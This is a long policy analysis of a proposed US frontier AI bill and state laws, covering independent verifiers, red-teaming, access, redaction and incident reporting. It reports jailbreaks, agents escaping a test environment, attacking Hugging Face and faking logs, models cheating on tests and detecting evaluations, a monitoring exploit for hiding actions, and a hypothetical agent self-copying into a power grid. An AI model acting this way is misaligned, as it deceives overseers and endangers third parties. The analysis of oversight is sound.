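The federal definition works badly when harm comes in many small pieces. If criminals used a model to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. An IVO might treat one gang's campaign as a single incident, but hardly the separate crimes of hundreds of unconnected fraudsters. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, observes that the government would learn about many kinds of incident under the bill but could act only on large ones. Reserving IVOs for catastrophes is reasonable, since courts and consumer protection agencies can deal with ordinary fraud. But the standard weighs all of a model's benefits against only its catastrophic risks, which is less reasonable, because the $2 billion of fraud would not count against the model unless the IVO chose to subtract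 it from the benefits.

A model that a company uses only internally could still escape control or attack other computers. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use. Illinois requires developers' frameworks to cover it too, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments to the state, normally every three months. The first version of SB 813 defined a developer as someone whose model was "deployed in the state", so it might not have covered a company with only unreleased models.

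The benefit test is hard to apply to an internal model because the model has no customers. If the model saves $50 million of engineers' time, it should fail the test when the chance of it causing a $1 trillion disaster is above 1 in 20,000. A developer that also counted the cures its model might one day help discover could justify a much larger risk. The bill would allow developers to count "anticipated" benefits without limiting how far in the future those benefits may be.

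An open-weight release lets anyone download a model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The federal bill counts releasing weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Suppose that a release would raise a model's benefits from $20 billion to $30 billion but also raise the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 25. The expected harm would rise from $1 billion to $40 billion, so a model that passed before release would now fail because its expected harm exceeded its benefits.

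The timing matters even more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after publication. The developer would have to publish its own risk assessments by the time of release, but the bill does not require an IVO's opinion first. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, though it might come after millions of downloads. The IVO should have to report before an open-weight model is released.

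The definition covers help with weapons only if the help is "not publicly available", which creates another problem when models have open weights. Once one open-weight model offers such help, developers of later models could argue that theirs add nothing new. The exclusion for public information applies only to information from sources other than general-purpose AI models, which suggests that the drafters did not intend this loophole. They should still close it explicitly. Illinois's phrase "expert-level assistance" avoids it.

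### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The Great American AI Act draft appears to have let government decide the acceptable level of risk. The Washington Examiner article, published the same month, says CAISI would set that level with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. The FRONTIER Act divides the decision between government and the IVOs. Congress would supply the formula, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for assessments and approve each IVO's methods, and the IVO would estimate the probabilities and benefits that determine the result.

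The bill's standard would be the same for every IVO in wording only, although Fathom praises the bill for holding developers and verifiers to "one public standard". An IVO that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 would approve the model in the example, and one that put it at 1 in 20 would reject it. The developer could then hire the first. This is a more specific form of the worry that private bodies will settle political questions, because the IVO would be making a political choice as part of a technical estimate.

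Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model to its developer. This is largely right, though it overlooks the IVO's separate judgement, which would go straight to the government. The bill would penalise a developer for failing to retain an IVO, give it access or respond to its report, but it lists no penalty for failing the benefit test itself. Unless the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order, a developer could respond to an adverse assessment by explaining what it intended to do, then release the model anyway.

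California's January 2026 draft would have given the private body even more control by letting each applicant propose its own definition of acceptable risk, as Connecticut's pilot does.

Government could take back much of the decision without doing the assessments itself. Congress could set ceilings for the worst disasters, and the Under Secretary could specify which benefits count, over what period, and how to combine conflicting estimates. The regulations could require each IVO to publish the probability it used, which would let the public see how much risk the IVO had accepted on their behalf. The bill would allow redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but publishing one number would rarely expose either.

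## Risk assessment and red-teaming duties

Estimating a model's risk requires testing the model and inspecting the company that built it. The FRONTIER Act describes what an IVO may see in far more detail than how it should test. Its rules for IVOs leave the choice of methods to IVOs' plans and later regulations, and do not mention red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail.

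### One assessment cycle

Suppose a very large developer has trained a new model, already uses it internally and plans to release it in two months. The cycle starts with the developer's own framework, in which it must identify its thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. One threshold might be the ability to guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the developer picks a stand-in, such as a score on questions about laboratory problems. The IVO has to judge whether the threshold is low enough and whether the stand-in accurately shows when a model has reached it.

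According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the first version of SB 813 required every applicant's plan to address cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "malign persuasion", and a model's autonomy and exfiltration, meaning its theft or escape. The federal definition of catastrophic risk has no equivalent of malign persuasion, so a federal IVO would have little reason to test whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale.

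The assessor then tests what the model can do. This requires a version without safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability that a clever user might still reach. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that limits on the number of queries can leave evaluators with too few results for statistical analysis. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer must explain in its framework how it uses a third party to assess whether the model will exceed the thresholds and how well the safeguards work. That third party need not be an IVO, and the bill sets no deadline for its tests, so the model could reach the public months before the IVO's next report.

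Red-teamers then attack the safeguards. They look above all for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safety rules on almost any subject. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside red-teamers had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. A red team hired for five hours might have found nothing and reported that the safeguards held. A red-teaming report is of little use unless it states how many people attacked the safeguards, how skilled they were, how long they spent and which version they attacked.

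Failed attacks provide only limited evidence that a model is secure. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. But a method that works once in 200 tries has a 22% chance of failing all 300 times, and a criminal who tried it 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

SB 813's first version would have let specialist "security vendors" do the red-teaming. An MRO would have certified and trained them, but the developer could have chosen and paid its own red-teamers. The FRONTIER Act has a safer arrangement, in which specialists work as the IVO's subcontractors and follow the same rules as the IVO on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

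Specialist firms can already show large differences between models. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Malicious instructions planted in requests worked 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also measured how often models cheated to get a better score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated most, at 62.8%. An IVO that ran only one of these tests could easily misjudge a company.

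The assessor must also look beyond the public product to internal models and the security of model weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a well-behaved public model and misses an internal one with wider permissions. Safeguards on the public version also don't stop thieves who copy the weights from running the model without them. The FRONTIER Act covers both problems by requiring frameworks to address the security of weights and extending an IVO's duties to internal use.

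A review of internal systems can find serious faults quickly. In the summer of 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI for three weeks to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* in The Straits Times. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

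The IVO would then write its six-monthly report, setting out the period covered, the materials and methods it used, and the weaknesses it found. It could report more often if the risks were high enough to justify it.

The last step is deciding when a change to the model calls for a new assessment. SB 813's first version left that to each MRO's plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, even a "substantial modification", such as a significant new feature, would not automatically trigger a new assessment by the IVO, though the Under Secretary could order one. Even small changes, such as switching on a new tool or loosening a filter, can raise the risk without altering the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring the public service automatically and continuously. An IVO could adopt this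 schedule under the FRONTIER Act, which calls for "ongoing assessment".

### What different kinds of access allow

Researchers call access to only a model's outputs "black-box" access and access to its internal workings "white-box" access, with "grey-box" access in between. An assessor also needs evidence about the company, which even white-box access cannot provide.

| Access | What the assessor sees | What it can support |
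|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Answers with safeguards on | Whether an ordinary user can get dangerous help |
| Special interface | Answers with safeguards off, often with the model's written reasoning | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |
| Model internals | The numbers inside the model as it works, and sometimes its weights | Whether there are hidden abilities or signs of deception that the answers do not reveal |
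| Company records and staff | Training logs, incident reports, use of computing power, interviews | Whether the company follows its procedures and has other risky models |

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each kind of access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditor's size, the number of examples it had and how much of the target model it could access. For two of the tasks, they scored the auditor on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

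The value of access to a model's internals depended on the task. More queries and a larger auditor helped much more than this access when the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups. Access to internals was much more useful than either for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final answers scored about 0.5 on this task, however many examples it had.

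An auditor detecting lies by language models scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal access. It scored 0.92 with 100 examples and a view of one internal layer, and 0.98 with that layer and all 3,000 examples. A developer that refuses to show an IVO its model's internals could therefore offer more data instead for some purposes, though not all.

The FRONTIER Act would entitle an IVO to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary". The Act does not specify whether this includes a model's internals, and a developer could argue that access through the special interface is enough. The Under Secretary's regulations should settle this task by task, as Goyal and colleagues recommend.

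Auditors need access to staff as much as to documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that auditors mainly need people who can explain what they are looking at. But he also worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees will find it hard to criticise them.

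A legal right of access would greatly improve on current practice, which depends on goodwill. AISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 it wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Developers can also set the terms of an investigation. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Two METR employees and a Redwood contractor produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, as Goyal and colleagues note, and could not query the main model involved. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went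 rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the episode had lasted two months, but OpenAI limited the inquiry to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that imposed such limits on its IVO would risk a fine, and the IVO would have to describe any limits that remained.

### Confidentiality and redaction

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A full account of how a safeguard fails could help attackers, and an assessor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer require its compliance auditor to work on site without taking notes or copies. Restrictions on an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

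The developer would publish a redacted version of the IVO's report within 30 days. It could remove trade secrets, personal information, anything that would endanger security, and details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms". That last exception is very broad, since an adequacy assessment is mostly about those mechanisms. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction in the public version. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed excessive, but members of the public could not. The reports would also be exempt from freedom of information requests.

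Assessors and developers have reached different compromises over what to publish from voluntary assessments. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary of their work on OpenAI's monitoring, while OpenAI received a 61-page report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that after METR reviewed the pace of Anthropic's research, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

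Apollo Research, which began a four-month assessment inside OpenAI in November, has better terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a further condition that Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An IVO would need at least this right.

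### Grading an assessment

Readers of a short public summary need to know how deeply the assessor looked, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could sell such audits, but the levels make it harder for an auditor to pass off a brief check as a thorough one.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it can catch | What it would miss |
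|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that are hard to draw out |
| 2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Carelessness and selective reporting of results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
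| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Determined deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1 the auditor relies largely on what the company tells it. At level 2 it repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff from several departments. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

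The FRONTIER Act's rules on access and timing would suit a level 2 audit. But the IVO would have to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level across all its frontier models, including internal ones, and a level 2 audit could miss a secret model. Level 3 would suit that task better, but it also requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, which the bill does not require.

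### What outside testers have found

Outside testers have repeatedly found dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI's work also suggests that testing may help improve safeguards. The time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but several hours is still not long for a determined attacker.

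Testers struggle to show that a model lacks an ability, because models become too capable for the tests to measure. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest test of hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in just over five hours, and AISI described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). METR has the same difficulty. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a human would need. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If a developer had set a threshold of 40 hours, METR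 could not have established whether the model exceeded it.

Evidence about how a model tends to behave is harder to interpret. All five frontier models AISI examined for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An assessor who did not read the records closely might mistake cheating for skill. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its detection software may miss cases.

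An IVO also has to watch what a model does, because it cannot rely on the model's answers about right and wrong. In an AISI test, agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press a person into approving it. AISI then replayed the scenario with a summary rewritten to make clear that the target was a real person. The model attacked just as often, although it agreed when asked that attacking would be harmful, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

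The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored these models. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report.

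METR also acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and that it mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A legal duty to cooperate would remove much of this pressure, though an IVO that a developer can replace would still face some.

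### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently during the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that AISI found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

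A pass can be much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model notices that it is being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a dangerous tendency. A safe model passes the test 98% of the time. A dangerous one passes 20% of the time if it does not notice the test and 95% of the time if it does.

| | Dangerous models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
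|---|---|---|
| No model notices the test | 20% | 2.2% |
| Dangerous models notice it 80% of the time | 80% | 8.3% |

A pass cuts the chance of danger from 10% to 2.2% if the model does not recognise that it is being tested, but only to 8.3% if it does, in which case the IVO learns very little. This is a reason for caution about reassuring results, such as those in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which found no confirmed cases of research sabotage by four models.

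Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. The researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen studied whether six models respected warnings, both in a test and in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in 57% to 84% of test cases, and 5% to 24% of real ones, the models remarked in their reasoning that they were in a test. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

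This is probably because the models often misjudged what the test was for. They respected warnings 61% of the time when they realised that they should, but only 23% of the time when they thought they should resist malicious instructions. The real cases only roughly matched the test, and six models is a small sample. Still, the study suggests that an IVO could not correct for test awareness simply by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

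The assessor's identity may itself be a clue to a model that it is being tested. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that models adapt to who they believe is asking. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when they took the person asking for an AI company employee. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

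One remedy is to study what models do in real use. Chiodo favours sampling a model when it does not expect scrutiny. Steinhardt replies that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen, and an IVO would also need strict rules to protect users' privacy. Another remedy is to begin evaluation earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose during development. Apollo's team at OpenAI will examine training data, earlier versions of models, and flagged behaviour from internal use. These are sensible additions to tests, but passing would still not be conclusive.

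### Are the methods too immature?

Critics of certification can point out that, as Krywko notes, there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. They can also cite the Center for Democracy and Technology, which says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. A certificate based on poor tests could be worse than none, because customers and officials would be less careful.

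In its account of its Paris workshop, Fathom accepts part of this criticism. It says that typical evaluations test mainly for harms that people already know how to measure, and that they use a handful of prompts, whereas real failures may emerge after hundreds of exchanges. Fathom argues that paying customers would lead verifiers to build better evaluations. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who spoke at the workshop, said that today's tools are the best so far and will only improve.

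This reply is convincing for problems that money can solve. METR needs longer tasks, AISI needs harder networks, and red-teamers need more hours. The reply is much weaker for test awareness, which has grown as models have improved. Steinhardt says researchers do not know how to solve it. Lie detection has a similar problem. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, detectors with full access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, more training examples made the detectors perform little better than guessing for two of the models.

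Developers may prefer cheap or lenient assessors. Public grants for research on methods, with the results open to every IVO, would therefore be a more reliable way to make progress on the hardest problems.

The objection that the science of evaluation is immature is strongest against SB 813's original certificates, because they would have shielded developers in court. It is much weaker against a report that lists faults and limits, because a working jailbreak or a hole in a monitoring system is real even if the science is immature.

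### What an assessor can attest today

A competent IVO with the access the FRONTIER Act promises could honestly sign statements such as these:

- The developer carried out the tests its framework requires, and the IVO repeated a sample of them with similar results.
- Six specialists spent 400 hours attacking the version now on sale and found two universal jailbreaks. The developer has blocked both, and the IVO has checked the fixes.
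- With safeguards off, the model failed most tasks in a specified set that a person would need to complete before making a particular weapon.
- The developer's monitoring missed 12 of the 200 forbidden actions that the IVO staged.

Each statement by an independent verification organisation (IVO) covers a particular version, period and amount of effort. An IVO could not honestly attest that no jailbreak exists, that the developer has no undisclosed models, or that a model that behaved well in tests will behave well elsewhere. It could estimate the probability of catastrophe, but only as a judgement with wide uncertainty.

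On the hardest questions, an IVO may have to report that it could not tell if its report is to be accurate. Financial auditors can decline to give an opinion, and the Under Secretary's rules should let IVOs do the same, provided they explain why. If the developer withheld evidence without a good reason, the IVO should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. If no adequate test exists, more access would not help, and the developer and the government would have to decide what to do without a technical answer.

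## Incident reporting, corrective action and emergency powers

An IVO may report only every six months, but urgent problems, such as the theft of a model's weights, can occur at any time. The FRONTIER Act therefore has separate rules for them. Developers would have to report certain events within days, IVOs would have to correct assessments that no longer held, and the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop using a model.

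### What developers must report

The bill's text in the U.S. House of Representatives defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

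The developer would have to report an incident to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. These duties would apply to every company that trains a frontier model, including those too small to need an IVO, and a breach could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill itself would require the report only to give the date, explain why the event qualified and state whether it involved internal use. It leaves any further contents to regulations.

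State laws cover fewer events than the federal bill. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share one definition, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. Theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The federal bill has almost the same four categories but omits that condition.

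Reporting deadlines also differ. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent threat, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). The RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers. The first federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have allowed 15 days.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has already been a serious test of California's law. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. Jonathan Snow, of the state's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. In July, Arnold and Llerena had thought that only the deception category could apply, and that it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or whether the hack showed materially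 increased catastrophic risk. METR reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so the case for a mandatory report is now stronger than it was when Snow spoke.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether developers obey SB 53, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law (SB 53 text, Counsel Stack). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

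Under the FRONTIER Act, the Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable as a loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, but the bill does not define "loss of control", and the commentary calls on Congress to clarify it. It also warns that reports could fall either because developers train models not to escape or because they unintentionally train them to escape only when nobody is watching. An IVO should therefore check that a developer's monitoring still works before treating a fall in reports as good news.

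Arnold and Llerena would widen the duty further, to cover events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or that expose failures of safety or security. To keep this manageable, a developer could send a short notice first and the details after it had dealt with the emergency. Their rule is better than one based on deception, because a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceiving it until someone has investigated.

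### One incident, day by day

Suppose an IVO gave a very large developer a favourable assessment in January. On 1 March, one of the developer's internal coding agents evades its monitoring and rents a server outside the company, where it runs for nine hours. The table assumes that everyone then takes as long to respond as the bill allows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Engineers find the server's logs, and the 72 hours begin |
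| 6 March | Deadline for the developer's incident report to the Under Secretary |
| 10 March | The IVO concludes that its January finding no longer holds |
| 17 March | Deadline for the IVO's supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer |
| 24 March | Deadline for the developer to tell the IVO what it has done or will do |
| 31 March | Deadline for the IVO's opinion on whether that is adequate |
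| 7 April | Deadline for the developer to send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary |

In the supplemental report, the IVO must explain what has changed, recommend corrections and judge whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. Because the Under Secretary and the developer receive the report together, the government would know about the weakness by 17 March. But the IVO would send its later opinion only to the developer, which could withhold it from the government until 7 April. If the IVO thought the corrections were inadequate, the government could find out a week later than necessary. The bill should require the IVO to send its opinion to both at once, as it does with its reports.

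A longer delay could come before the IVO's seven days begin. They start when the IVO concludes that its earlier finding no longer holds, and the bill sets no limit on how long it may take to reach that conclusion. The developer would have to give the IVO its incident report only on request, so the IVO might not know there was a report to request. The Under Secretary could fill this gap by ordering an extra assessment after an incident, but it would be simpler to require the developer to send its IVO a copy of every incident report.

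The developer could keep using the agent throughout these five weeks unless someone found an imminent danger.

### Emergency orders

Separately from this timetable, an IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Suppose that on 12 March the IVO learns that the agent made copies of itself, which are still running and have entered the control systems of a regional power grid. It must make the referral by 15 March.

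The Secretary could then issue a provisional order on the basis of a preliminary determination. Normally the developer would first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to respond, but the Secretary could skip these steps if the danger was too imminent to wait. The order could stop a model's development and internal use as well as its public release. Unless it provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Violating the order could carry a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

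A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so one served on 16 March would lapse by 30 April. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. If the developer and the Secretary both took the full time, the decision would come on 25 April, leaving five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the developer could resume using the model, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order over the same conduct without materially different facts.

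A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time, and would have to lift it once the risk had passed. The developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but in most cases courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued. These are reasonable limits on a power that could shut down most of a company's business, though the timetable is demanding for a new office that the bill does not fund.

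An order against the developer would not by itself shut down copies on other people's servers. Police and cybersecurity agencies would have to find those copies, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill has no plan for coordinating those agencies with the Commerce Department. An order also would not bind people who had already downloaded an open-weight model and were acting independently of its developer.

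The same commentary observes that an IVO's referral is the only mandatory route to an emergency order, and only about five companies would have an IVO. A smaller frontier developer would report a loss of control to the Under Secretary, who would have no duty to tell the Secretary. The commentary also criticizes the bill for giving officials no power to demand documents. This is less of a problem for the largest developers, because an IVO would have a right to their records and officials could obtain the materials behind its report. The criticism is fair for smaller developers, because officials would have to rely on what the developer chose to tell them, even though a small company's model might be just as dangerous.

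### Withdrawing a certificate

Under the first version of SB 813, the private body (the MRO) had to decertify any model that did not meet its requirements, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It could act without waiting for the government. Each applicant's plan also had to explain how developers would disclose risks and incidents to the MRO and fix problems found after certification, and how the MRO would enforce whistleblower protections.

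Decertification could have been a powerful threat, because a developer that lost its certificate would have lost its legal defence against lawsuits over any later injury. An MRO could have used that threat to press a developer to fix a problem that was serious but not imminent, the kind of problem the FRONTIER Act is least able to address.

But the threat of losing certification had limits. The developer could have kept selling the model if the sales were worth more than the legal protection. The MRO might have hesitated to punish a client that paid its fees. While the MRO was deciding, the developer could still have used its legal defence against people injured in the meantime, even if the MRO already knew about the weakness that hurt them. A better rule would have let an MRO suspend a certificate as soon as it found a serious problem and restore it after checking the repair.

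The FRONTIER Act does not protect whistleblowers, although the Great American AI Act draft did. An employee could report an incident through the same confidential channel as any member of the public, but nothing in the bill would stop the developer from firing them for doing so. This is a serious omission because a developer that hides an incident from the government will probably hide it from its IVO too, and an employee may be the only person able to reveal it.

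### Between a recommendation and an order

In the simpler incident, the agent ran for nine hours and did no damage. The IVO recommends that the developer cut its internal agents off from the internet until their monitoring improves. The developer replies that this would slow its research and that it will retrain its security staff instead. On 31 March the IVO states that this is inadequate, and the Under Secretary learns this a week later. No part of the bill clearly lets the government insist on the correction, though several might seem to.

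The bill penalises a developer for failing to respond, but not for refusing to act. A developer that made every correction but replied ten days late could therefore owe up to $10 million, while one that replied on time and did very little might owe nothing.

The bill also penalises false statements, so the government could fine a developer that claimed, in its response to a routine assessment, to have disconnected its agents when it had not. But this rule does not expressly cover responses to supplemental reports, which deal with the more urgent problems. It also does little about a developer that openly declines to act, or one that makes an honest plan and later abandons it.

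A more promising route is to enforce the developer's duty to comply with its own frontier AI framework, which a court could do by injunction. If the framework committed the developer to making the corrections its IVO recommended, the government could ask a court to enforce that commitment. Few developers would volunteer such a commitment, and one that did could later weaken its framework and would have 30 days afterwards to publish its reasons. The Under Secretary could try to make the commitment a minimum requirement for all frameworks, but a developer might challenge this in court, since the bill mostly requires a framework to describe how the developer manages risk.

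The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This probably refers to IVOs having to correct their own work, rather than to a power to order developers to take corrective action. The phrase appears among the instructions for supervising IVOs, and developers are not licensed.

Finally, the Secretary could try to interpret the emergency power broadly. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, any such risk that exists today is "present", even if the disaster is years away. That reading would let the Secretary act on almost any serious weakness and would require IVOs to refer far more cases. But it would make the word "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court might well reject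 it. A cautious Secretary would probably wait until harm was close.

It is reasonable not to make an IVO's advice binding, because its judgements about rare disasters are uncertain and a private organisation that could compel a developer to change its product would effectively be a regulator. The solution is to let the government give the order, after hearing both the IVO and the developer. Fathom, which strongly supports the bill, similarly wants the government to have "a fuller range of tools to act upstream", so that it can press companies to close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom, 2026). Trahan's November outline would let officials order corrections.

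Such an order could be much milder than an emergency suspension. In the example, the Under Secretary might give the developer 30 days to improve its monitoring and restrict its agents' internet access until the IVO had tested the result. The developer would work somewhat more slowly but could keep selling its public products. If officials can only ask for a repair or shut down a model, they will usually ask for the repair, and developers will know that a shutdown is unlikely.

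### The Medicare breach

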